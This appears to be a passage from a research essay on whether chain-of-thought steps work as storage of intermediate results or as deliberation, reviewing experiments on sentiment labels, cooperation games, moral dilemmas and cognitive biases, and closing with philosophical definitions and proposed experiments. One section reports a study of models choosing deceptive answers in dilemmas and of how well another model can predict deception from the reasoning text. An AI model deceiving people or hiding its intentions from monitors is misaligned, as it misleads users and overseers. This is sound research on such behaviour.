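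### Sentiment and emotion

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) had models label film reviews as positive or negative, product reviews on a five-point scale, and social media posts with one of 27 emotions. They scored the labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false ones. On average, reasoning lowered the score by 4.8 points with two labels and 3.6 with five, and raised it by 2.0 with 27.

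These averages combine two comparisons. In five pairs, a reasoning-trained model competes with the ordinary model it was built from. In the other seven, the same model has its reasoning switched off and on. Separating them gives a different picture. These are the average changes when the prompt contained no worked examples, calculated from the paper's results:

| Number of labels | Reasoning-trained model against its base (F1 points) | Same model, reasoning on against off (F1 points) |
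|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.9 | +0.5 |
| 5 | −7.6 | +0.5 |
| 27 | −2.2 | +4.3 |

The losses on simple labels come from the middle column, which compares models that differ in training as well as reasoning. One pair has a large influence on that column: DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on film reviews, but both reached 99.3 once the prompt included examples. When the same model was tested with and without reasoning, its scores on simple labels were almost unchanged on average, although individual differences with five labels ranged from −10.2 to +12.2. On the 27 emotions, six of the seven models improved.

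Huang and Wang suggest that deliberation helps only with finer distinctions. A model might dwell on a weak subplot in a clearly favourable review and change its verdict, whereas telling disappointment from sadness requires attention to context. That would be deliberation in roughly the ordinary sense. But the gain on emotions also fits Nadgir and colleagues' theory that steps help most when a single choice has many options. Emotions also left more room to improve, since without reasoning the seven models scored 22 to 38 on them and 95 to 98 on film reviews.

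### Six tasks chosen to find losses

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which chain-of-thought does harm. They chose six on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and models did consistently worse on three of them:

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
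| Artificial grammar | Judge whether a string fits the pattern in 15 examples | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Face recognition | Find the same person among five pictures | All six models fell, by 2.0 to 14.4 points |
| Labels with exceptions | Learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated passes | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes instead of 2.9 |
| Logical inconsistency | Decide whether two statements conflict | Mixed: on one set, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
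| Tilting cups | Estimate a water level from a picture | No significant change |
| Choosing an apartment | Pick the best of four, each with 80 features | Mostly positive: on the hardest set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 50% to 62% |

The paper's best-known figure is a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task. It compares o1-preview, which scored 57.7%, with GPT-4o answering directly, which scored 94.0% on the same 440 problems. Liu and colleagues used a different model as the baseline because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points with chain-of-thought on the full set is better evidence. Of the eight models tested both with and without chain-of-thought, seven did worse with it, mostly by less than 10 points.

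The grammar task is formal, since a small automaton generates the strings, but the model isn't given the rules and has to infer them from examples. Written steps help a model carry out a procedure it already has, and it has no procedure for this task. This explanation fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that chain-of-thought does badly when models learn a task from examples.

The vehicle task gives the clearest evidence about the content of the reasoning steps. One feature predicts the label for eight vehicles in ten, while the licence plate identifies every vehicle. After each guess the model receives the right label, which stays in its context, so it could look up the answer by licence plate on later passes. With direct answers, GPT-4o soon got all ten right. With chain-of-thought, it was still getting about eight right after 15 passes, the score it would get by relying on the one feature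 alone. When Liu and colleagues firmly told the models to match licence plates, chain-of-thought did as well as direct answers. The models were still writing steps, so the loss seems to have come from the strategy in those steps rather than from reasoning itself.

In the apartment task, the models turned what looks like a judgement into a sum by estimating how much each feature mattered and adding up the results. The correct answer was the apartment with the highest average rating, so the gains fit the stored-results reading well.

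Because Liu and colleagues went looking for failures, their results don't show how often chain-of-thought hurts.

### Whether to contribute

In a public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or contribute them to a shared pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally. If k of the other players contribute, a player ends up with:

- 50(k + 1) points by contributing;
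- 100 + 50k points by keeping the money.

A player always gets 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. Yet each player gets 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play this game once per trial, with 100 trials per condition. When the model answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials. This rate was much lower when it wrote out five or six reasoning steps first, and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half.

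They then compared ordinary models with reasoning-trained ones, and included the prisoner's dilemma, a similar game for two players. The table shows how many times in 100 trials each model cooperated, without and with trained reasoning:

| Models compared | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
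| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

Only the last row uses the same model in both conditions, and it shows the smallest changes apart from that of DeepSeek-V3 in the prisoner's dilemma, which barely cooperated to begin with. Differences in training may therefore explain much of the effect in the other rows, but they can't explain GPT-4o's drop from 96% to 33%, because the model was the same throughout.

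Which choice is correct depends on whether the goal is the best result for the group or for the player, and a researcher would have to decide that before reporting a gain in accuracy. When Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds, four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points and four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, though, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions.

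The content of the steps plausibly changed GPT-4o's decision. In one trial, the model clarified the objective, examined and compared the consequences of each choice, and then considered uncertainty and its own self-interest. Such a comparison can show that keeping the money earns the player 50 more points. The decision follows from that result only if the player's own points are what matters, a goal that the model supplied itself and the instructions never stated.

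Li and Shirado's experiment shows that reasoning can reverse a social decision, but not how much of the change came from the content of the steps. They did not test filler text, or steps that work out the group's total. The chain-of-thought condition also required a structured output format, while direct answers were plain text.

### Whether to tell the truth

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas with an honest option and a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost that person a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. For direct answers, a forced baseline, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the two options immediately after the dilemma. In the other condition, the model first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or as many as it chose.

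The main experiments used six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. When answering directly, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made that option more likely in all three families, and more sentences of reasoning generally strengthened the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but the level of reasoning effort hardly mattered.

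Some of this shift cannot come from the content of the steps. Yuan and colleagues took dilemmas on which reasoning had changed the answer, and made models answer before the first sentence of reasoning and after each one. Often the model had already switched to honesty before the first sentence, when it had only been told to reason. The instruction in Sin and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect on accuracy. Models also usually settled on their final choice long before they finished reasoning, so much of the later text made no difference to the decision, though the early sentences may have.

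Yuan and colleagues also argue that the reasoning text is a poor guide to the decision. They cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning just before it revealed the model's choice and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict that choice. The predictions were right for 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which the researchers describe as no better than chance.

That description is misleading. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the texts that ended in deception and only about 3% of those that ended in honesty. Half the texts were of each kind, so its accuracy was 75%, and about 95% of its predictions of deception were correct. If it had learned nothing from the texts, it would have predicted deception equally often for both kinds. The reasoning therefore contained a good deal of information about the decision, though many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons with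 no sign of a coming lie.

Different models also tended to switch to honesty on different dilemmas. Of the dilemmas on which at least one of two models switched, both switched on only 17% on average. If reasoning worked by uncovering a convincing case for honesty, the overlap should be larger. The small overlap therefore supports the view that the effect depends more on the individual model than on the arguments a dilemma offers.

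Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance, including writing text, tends to push a model towards honesty. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new response or adding random noise to the network's activity reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. The starting rates explain some of this difference. If a model chose "honest" at random 80% of the time, a new sample would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones.

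Their measurements inside the network avoid part of this problem. The researchers took pairs of internal states that led to the same answer and moved gradually from one to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer stayed the same along the whole path for all 192 pairs that led to an honest answer, but for only 161 of the 192 that led to a deceptive one. In Qwen3-4B, it stayed the same for every pair of both kinds until the researchers added noise, and even then the difference between the two kinds was small. So the instruction to reason explains part of the shift towards honesty, but there is only weak evidence that the content of the reasoning explains little of the rest.

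### Replacing the model's argument

The best way to test the effect of the reasoning's content is to keep the model in reasoning mode and change what the reasoning says. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, includes a small experiment of this kind. For 30 dilemmas with two possible actions, experts wrote about 500 words of reasoning in favour of each action. The researchers then replaced the model's own reasoning with one of these texts and recorded which action the model chose.

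GPT-oss-120b changed its original choice 2.0% of the time when the expert's text supported that choice, and 80.7% of the time when the text argued for the other action. The model was in reasoning mode in both cases and the texts were of similar length, so their content must explain the difference.

This is like changing a carried digit in a multiplication. Like that test, it shows that the model uses what is in its reasoning, but not that the model's own reasoning normally determines its answer. The experts also argued for a definite verdict, so the model may have followed that verdict without using their reasons. Giving the model the same considerations without a verdict would help to show whether the reasons have an effect of their own.

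A hint in the question can also make the reasoning steps nearly irrelevant. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 examples from Scruples, a dataset of everyday ethical judgements. When the prompt included a cue, such as a remark that an expert favours one answer, most of the model's chains contained no step that substantially changed the outcome. So although arguments inserted by researchers can determine a moral choice, written arguments have almost no influence when something else has already determined it.

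The main part of *MOREBENCH* grades how well models reason about the dilemmas, using more than 23,000 criteria written by experts. On average, the reasoning of 14 models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. For commercial models, the graders usually saw summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some of the weighing. Scores on the benchmark barely correlated with scores on mathematics and programming tests, so a model that calculates well in written steps doesn't seem certain to weigh reasons well.

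### Training models to think before they reply

Most of the reasoning-trained models discussed so far learned to reason largely on problems with checkable answers. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, instead trained models to think before open-ended replies, such as essay outlines and meal plans. They used about 7,500 requests from real users. For each request x, the model wrote reasoning z and then a reply y. A second model, trained on human preferences, gave the reply a score r(y, x), and training aimed to maximise

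E[r(y, x)]

The score does not depend on z, so the model could develop whatever reasoning led to better replies. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a counterpart to every thinking model in the same way but without reasoning. Comparing each pair isolates the effect of thinking much better than comparing GPT-4o with o1.

Here are the scores without and with thinking. "Chat" is the average of three benchmarks:

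| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after practice on example replies | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after practice on example replies | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no practice | 9.8 → 15.6 | 47.5 → 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no practice | 23.5 → 29.0 | 50.7 → 54.0 |

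Thinking improved chat in all six cases, by 3.3 to 8.2 points, and creative writing in five of them. Language models judged the replies, so these points measure how good the replies seemed to the judges and are not comparable with accuracy points on GSM8K.

The last two rows are especially relevant to the 2024 pattern. Before this training, Bhaskar and colleagues prompted the same two models to think first, and their chat scores fell slightly, by 0.3 and 1.0 points. After training, thinking added 5.8 and 5.5 points. The untrained models could barely hold a conversation, which limited what prompting could achieve, but the contrast shows that prompting can fail to reveal a benefit that appears after training. The type of training also matters. Models of similar size that had learned to reason on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the models trained to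 think about ordinary requests.

Sprague and colleagues found only a mild benefit when they prompted models to plan long answers. The newer results suggest that the size of this benefit depended partly on what those models had learned to do with written steps. A small gain from prompting therefore doesn't show that written steps are of little use for a kind of task.

However, the chat results don't show how the steps help. After training, Llama 3.1 8B began to list the constraints in a request and revise its plans. Listing constraints fits the stored-results reading, because the model needs that information while it writes the reply. Revising a plan is closer to deliberation. To find out which of them produces the gain, researchers could alter the listed constraints or delete the revisions and check whether the reply changes.

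## Deliberation, and whether the argument from the pattern goes through

We need to define deliberation before we can say that a revised plan is closer to it than a list of constraints is. So far, the argument from the pattern shows at most that large gains correlate with the need for intermediate results. To conclude that written steps work as storage and not as deliberation, its defenders also need a definition of deliberation under which the two are rival explanations, and a reason to expect deliberation to produce a different pattern of gains.

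### What philosophers mean by deliberation

In the thinnest sense, people deliberate when they settle a question by going through a sequence of thoughts. Hambly's *Practical Deliberation is Normative* defines deliberation as "a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind". Even in this sense, someone who meditates in the hope that an answer will occur to them isn't deliberating, because they aren't considering anything that bears on the question.

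Two cases help separate the thicker senses. In the first, a person divides 952 by 7 on paper. Seven goes into 9 once and leaves 2, into 25 three times and leaves 4, and into 42 six times, so the answer is 136. In the second, a person chooses between two jobs using a written list. One job pays more, while the other is more interesting and closer to a sick parent. Both people are deliberating in the thin sense, and both rely on what they have written.

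**Following a rule.** In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome describes conscious reasoning, which is how people usually deliberate. In this kind of reasoning, some of a person's attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, cause a new one. The person must be conscious of what those attitudes are about and must derive the new one by applying a rule. The rule can be a bad one, and the person need not be able to state it, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Broome adds that the person must operate on meanings and not on symbols, so a pupil doing long division who brings down the next digit without knowing what the digits stand for would not seem to be reasoning, even though the pupil is following a rule.

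In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) argues that a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. He calls this the Taking Condition, and it is meant to separate inference from mere association. Someone who remembers heavy rain in the night and concludes that the streets are full of puddles has made an inference. A gloomy person who always follows "I am having so much fun" with "there is so much suffering in the world" is only associating the two thoughts, because they don't take the first to support the second. A pupil who understands why the remainder carries over meets the condition at every step of the division. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) explicitly sets aside practical reasoning, so his account covers the belief that one job is better but not the decision to take it.

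Hambly writes about deliberation over what to do, in which people bring to mind and weigh what they take to be reasons. It involves choosing between competing ends, so finding the means to an end doesn't count. In Broome's example of practical reasoning, a person intends to go to a conference, learns that they must register in advance, and so forms the intention to register. By Hambly's definition, this person is not deliberating, and neither is the person doing long division.

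Hambly also argues that people need normative concepts, such as the concept of a reason, to deliberate about what to do. We can't decide between law school and a job in philosophy by asking what Napoleon would do, for example, because we don't see the answer as relevant. In a choice between identical packets of cereal, we see no reason to prefer either, so we can only pick one. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein thinks that a person can weigh considerations without thinking of them as reasons. Hambly replies that exactly the same considerations bear on whether to eat at a restaurant and on whether we ought to eat there.

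| Sense of deliberation | Long division on paper | Choosing a job with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a question by a sequence of thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Applying a rule to the contents of attitudes (Broome) | Yes, if the person thinks about numbers and not just digits | Only if some rule leads from the list to a decision |
| Taking premises to support a conclusion (Boghossian) | Yes, if the person sees why each step follows | Yes, for the belief that one job is better |
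| Weighing reasons for competing ends (Hambly) | No | Yes |

Much of the disagreement about chain-of-thought comes from switching between these senses of deliberation. Only the last sense clearly excludes calculation. If deliberation instead means settling a question in steps, a model that multiplies in writing is already doing something like it, and the contrast between deliberation and storage disappears.

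### A definition that experiments can test

Taken literally, most of these definitions make the answer depend on whether a language model is conscious or has beliefs, which accuracy scores can't show. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that if reasoning requires beliefs and models have none, then models don't reason. They contrast such demanding accounts with ones that define reasoning by the kind of process involved.

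A less demanding account has independent support. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, gives the example of a child who hears the front door open and infers that her father is home. She probably has no concept of one thing supporting another, yet it would be odd to deny that she made an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose that the core of inference is a transition guided by rules built into a cognitive system. They think such a transition is enough for an implicit kind of taking.

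For experiments on language models, we can keep the role that weighing plays and drop the requirement of consciousness. On this functional definition, a model deliberates if:

- it has considerations that favour different answers;
- its answer depends on how strongly they favour each one;
- a new consideration, or an error it finds, can change the answer.

Long division by a fixed procedure fails the first condition. A proof in which the model finds a gap and starts again can meet all three, so deliberation in this sense is not limited to moral or personal choices.

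The definition also excludes cues that merely bring an answer to mind. Mentioning Australia's other cities may help a model recall Canberra, but it gives no reason to believe that Canberra is the capital. Factual priming is not deliberation, and is closer to the gloomy person's association of ideas than to inference.

### The argument against deliberation

With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

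1. Gains from chain-of-thought are large on multi-step symbolic tasks and small elsewhere.
2. What the tasks with large gains have in common is the need to hold and update intermediate results.
3. If written steps worked as deliberation, they would help on a wide range of tasks.
4. Storage and deliberation are rival explanations.

So written steps work mainly as storage.

The first and third premises are supposed to rule out deliberation, and the second gives storage as the alternative. The argument needs the fourth because without it, evidence for storage would not count against deliberation.

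Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because extra computation is another possible explanation for the gains, besides storage and deliberation. It probably explains a good part of the gains on simple factual questions. A defender of the argument therefore has to rule it out separately, which is easier for long calculations, where filler text recovers little of the gain, than for recall.

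### Gains outside symbolic tasks

The first premise describes the 2024 results well. Ariel and colleagues found hidden reasoning in direct answers, and correcting for it would probably strengthen the premise.

Later results are less favourable. Reasoning improved trivia answers in Ma and Hewitt's tests and chat replies in Bhaskar and colleagues'. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), it also improved moral judgement. Models made yes-or-no moral decisions on four datasets, either giving a bare label or reasoning in writing first. Reasoning raised average accuracy for every model family, though by different amounts.

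A defender of the argument can reply that symbolic tasks still gain most. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, gained far more on mathematics than on trivia. But the argument depends on gains elsewhere being small, on the assumption that deliberation would help widely. If written steps do help widely, even by unequal amounts, the pattern is consistent with deliberation. The argument is therefore strongest for the prompted models of 2024 and much weaker for models trained to reason.

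### Other things the gaining tasks share

Besides their need for intermediate results, tasks with large gains differ from the others in at least three ways that could affect the gain.

The simplest is room for improvement, since a model that already scores 75% can't gain 50 points. To allow for this, we can calculate what share of the errors chain-of-thought removed in Sprague and colleagues' experiments:

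share of errors removed = gain / (100 − direct accuracy)

| Category | Direct answer (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | +27.6 | 36 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | +10.9 | 20 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | +4.2 | 16 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | +2.0 | 5 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | +0.9 | 4 |

The order stays the same, so room for improvement can't explain the pattern. It does explain some of the gap between symbolic and knowledge tasks, which is much smaller on this measure. Some errors on commonsense questions may also be impossible to remove, because people can reasonably disagree about the answers.

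The objection about checkable answers is harder to dismiss, because programs can mark answers in mathematics and formal logic, which makes it easy for developers to reward models for getting them right. A reasoning-trained model may therefore gain most on mathematics because that is where it learned to use written steps. Bhaskar and colleagues' results support this concern, since models that had learned to reason on mathematics did poorly at chat and creative writing. This training can't be the whole explanation, because prompted models showed the pattern before it became common.

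But those earlier models had still learned from human writing, and people write out their working for mathematics far more often than for everyday judgements. A model prompted to reason step by step therefore has many good examples to imitate when it solves an equation, but few when it decides what someone meant by a remark. The pattern may partly reflect which kinds of thinking people write down.

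The best reply is to compare tasks that share a subject, a format and a kind of training data, but differ in how many intermediate results must be carried forward. Kurtulush did this within GSM8K, where the gain was much larger on problems with four or more calculations than on shorter ones. Neither checkable answers nor the habits of mathematical writing explain that difference very well. Yet problems with a single calculation also gained a lot, and MuSiQue gained nothing on average, so the need for intermediate results affects the gain but doesn't fully determine it.

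Experiments that don't rely on the pattern support the premise better, such as the one in which Zhu and colleagues altered written numbers. That experiment shows what the steps did in the model and task it tested. The pattern across tasks can suggest where else to look for the same mechanism, but it can't show that the mechanism is there, because it is only a correlation with task type.

### Where deliberation ought to help

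The third premise is that deliberation would help on a wide range of tasks. But people don't usually deliberate about whether a cup can hold water, and would gain little if they did. Most questions in commonsense benchmarks are like this. They involve no competing ends and few considerations to compare, so the absence of a gain on them is weak evidence about deliberation. A fair test needs questions where quick answers tend to be wrong and further thought could correct them.

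Psychologists attribute several well-known biases to quick, intuitive judgement, and hold that deliberate reasoning can override them. An example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number draws people's estimates towards it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning reduces six such biases in language models, using 30 management decisions. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, with answers on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The score was

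s = k(μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>C</sub>) / (n − 1)

where μ<sub>T</sub> is the average answer to the version with the bias, μ<sub>C</sub> is the average answer to the neutral one, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people show. On an 11-point scale, for example, a shift from 4 to 7 in that direction gives a score of 0.3.

Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions in four families of models, and reasoning did not reduce the shifts in any of them. GPT-5.1's average shift was 0.243 without reasoning and 0.299 with it. Across the four families, reasoning increased the shift by an average of 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The increase could be chance, but the interval extends only slightly below zero, which is hard to reconcile with the reduction that the comparison with human deliberation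 would predict.

This is better evidence against the deliberation reading than anything from commonsense benchmarks, but it has limits. The models didn't think for long. Offered up to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 and GPT-5.1 used 118. The size of the shift also doesn't show whether a model fell for a bias or overcorrected. Only anchoring shifted decisions in the same direction as in humans. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model, though with five decisions per bias, only the reversal for framing was reliable. If a model recognises a familiar framing test and overcorrects, it is still deliberating, though poorly, and more thinking might make its score worse.

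When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell more than it did with extra thinking. It fell on all five decisions that tested it, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The numbers were already in the question, so restating them added no new information. Either the instruction or the repeated text must have changed how the models used the numbers.

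A second objection is that accuracy can't detect deliberation where there is no agreed answer. Researchers can still check whether reasoning changes the choice. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, and then with it on. Each model gave a verdict and named the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarian (judging by consequences) or deontological (judging by duties). Madur took the most common of three responses in each condition:

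| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed (%) | Named framework changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 | 15 |

Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the justification more often than it changes the verdict. These small changes may overstate the effect of reasoning. When a model answered the same scenario three times in the same mode, its verdict varied on 0 to 7 scenarios and its framework on 4 to 22. Taking the most common response removes some of this variation, but without a second set of runs in the same mode we can't tell how much of the change came from reasoning.

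On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of pairs that agreed also rose with reasoning, from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Reasoning may not explain the rise, because Madur picked these scenarios for their disagreement, and cases selected that way tend to show less disagreement when measured again. The rise also wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas and found that reasoning made them more decisive and their justifications more coherent, but could also move their choices further from human norms.

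A low rate of changed verdicts doesn't show that a model isn't deliberating, since people often think a matter over and keep their first answer. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the question is what explains the gains, and deliberation that never changes an answer can't explain any. For moral choices, then, the deliberation reading requires that answers change and that the changes depend on the considerations in the text. The drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado found shows that answers changed, but not that those considerations caused the change.

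### Deliberation needs storage too

The fourth premise, that storage and deliberation are competing explanations, is the least convincing. The person choosing between two jobs keeps a list because it is hard to hold every consideration in mind at once. If the list improves the decision, it does so by storing those considerations, and the person is still deliberating.

Boghossian discusses a similar case, in which a proof is too long to keep in one's head and the mathematician has to write down the earlier steps and look back at them. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, Boghossian treats memory that merely preserves earlier results as a background condition of the reasoning. The justification for the conclusion comes from the steps and the inferences between them, and such memory adds nothing to it.

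This distinction matters for interpreting a gain, which measures only what writing adds. Suppose the mathematician can prove the theorem with paper but never without it. The paper then accounts for the whole difference in success, even though the mathematician proves the theorem. Similarly, a model's gain could come entirely from storing results in the written steps, even if the model uses those steps to deliberate.

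Some philosophers go further and hold that external notes can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address and walks to 53rd Street. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead. His notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so on this view he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

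Otto's notebook raises a problem for experiments on written steps, even if we don't accept that a notebook can contain beliefs. Changing an entry changes where Otto goes, just as changing a carried digit changes a model's product. Both tests show that the process depends on the text, but not whether the process is a simple lookup or careful thought. Someone weighing two jobs from a list with the wrong salary would also reach a different decision.

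If anything, the comparison fits language models better than people. Levy and colleagues point out that people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, whereas a model's text is the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. Any deliberation over many passes would have to go through the text, so we should expect it to look like storage.

The comparison has a limit, however. Millière and Buckner note that when people write out a proof, each line is a key part of the input to the next, which isn't always true for models. They cite studies in which models did well, and sometimes better, after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. In such cases the text probably isn't working as notes in the ordinary sense, either for calculation or for deliberation.

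The best defence of the argument accepts that deliberation needs storage and asks what else it contributes. If a bare record of results helps as much as the full reasoning, there is nothing left for deliberation to explain. We can write this as

extra contribution = accuracy with the full steps − accuracy with the stored results alone

On long multiplication, deliberation adds little or nothing beyond storing results, since Zhu and colleagues' models did just as well when the steps contained only numbers and symbols. This is good evidence that the steps help on that task by storing results, and the argument doesn't assume that storage and deliberation exclude each other.

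The test is harder to apply to a choice. Suppose the person with two job offers scores each consideration out of ten and adds them up. Someone who received only the scores could reach the same decision by addition, so the extra contribution would again be zero. But most of the deliberation went into choosing the scores, such as deciding that being near a sick parent deserves a nine. A fair test would supply only what was available before the scoring, such as the salaries and distances, and check whether the full reasoning still made a difference.

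Something similar happens on mathematical problems that have no obvious method. If written steps are like the variables in a program, a general-purpose model must first choose which program to run, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. It can't make that choice just by storing values, though it might make it in one pass without weighing alternatives. Plans and doubts were important in Bogdan and colleagues' replacement experiment, so deliberation could contribute on such problems, but nobody has shown that the choice of method depends on weighing alternatives in the text.

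### What each reading predicts

The three readings often predict the same result, so gains alone do little to show which one is right. The table gives the simplest form of each reading, and the last column shows where they differ.

| Case | Stored results | Added computation | Deliberation | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks | Gain grows with the number of results to carry forward | Gain grows with the number of tokens, whatever they say | Gain is largest when there are methods to compare or errors to find | All predict a gain, but for different reasons |
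| Single-hop recall (one fact, no steps) | No gain | Gain | Gain only if the model compares possible answers | Stored results against added computation |
| Filler text | Little or no gain | About the same gain as real steps | No gain | Added computation against the other two |
| Altered written values | Answer follows the altered value | Answer stays the same | Answer follows the value unless the model finds the error | Added computation against the other two; deliberation also differs if the error is detectable |
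| Moral choices | Change only if there are separate findings to combine | Any change also appears with filler | Change depends on the considerations and their strength | All three |

None of the readings explains every row. The added-computation reading fits the recall results well, since filler produced much of the gain there, but it fits the results on altered values badly. The stored-results reading fits the results on altered values and on the number of calculations in a problem, but it fails to predict the gains on single facts. The deliberation reading has some support from moral choices, since the experts' arguments in *MOREBENCH* usually changed the model's choice, but it does not obviously explain the gain from repeating "Let me think."

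The rows are also not fully independent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that filler works by giving a model room to store intermediate results internally. If so, a gain from filler would support a broader version of the stored-results reading, in which the results need not be stored in words. A defender of stored results can accept this broader version, but then can't also use the failure of filler on other tasks as evidence that storage matters.

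### Experiments that would separate them

The most useful experiment on deliberation would put all the relevant considerations in the question. For example, a model choosing between two jobs would receive a short list of the salaries, distances and other considerations, then answer either directly or after written reasoning. If reasoning helps only by storing considerations, it should make little difference, because the list is already there. If it helps the model weigh them, the model's choices should become more sensitive to how strong each one is. Researchers could test this without an agreed right answer by raising one salary gradually and measuring when the choice changes, with and without reasoning. They could also reverse the order of the list, which shouldn't matter to a model that is weighing well.

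The model might still store the scores it gives each consideration, so a further condition should supply those scores without the reasoning that led to them. If the choices stay the same, the later text only combined the scores, and the researchers would need to examine how the model arrived at them.

Changing values in a model's written reasoning can distinguish storage from deliberation if some of the errors are detectable. Researchers could change a number so that it either contradicts the question or fits everything else the model has read. A model that only reads back stored values should follow both kinds of error equally often, while one that checks its work should reject the contradictory number more often. Zhang and colleagues' model learned to recover correct values from its earlier internal activity, so researchers should also block access to that activity before crediting a correction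 to written checking.

For moral and social choices, the same model should answer in at least five conditions:

- a forced direct answer;
- the instruction to reason, followed by an immediate answer;
- filler text of the same length as its reasoning;
- its own reasoning;
- its own reasoning with one consideration removed or reversed, and any stated verdict deleted.

Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of the instruction, which Yuan and colleagues found could change answers before the first sentence of reasoning. The filler condition would measure what extra computation adds. The last two conditions would show whether the choice depends on the considerations themselves. Each condition also needs repeated runs, so that ordinary variation between answers isn't mistaken for an effect of reasoning, as it may have been in Madur's comparison.

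Finally, researchers could test the second and third premises together by building some problems that need one dependent result and others that need ten. Within each group, some problems would have a single obvious method, and others would have considerations pointing to different answers. The gain should depend mainly on the number of results if the stored-results reading is right, and mainly on the conflict between considerations if the deliberation reading is right. Existing benchmarks rarely separate these two factors. GSM8K has many dependent results and little conflict, most commonsense questions have little of either, and the murder mysteries in MuSR have both.
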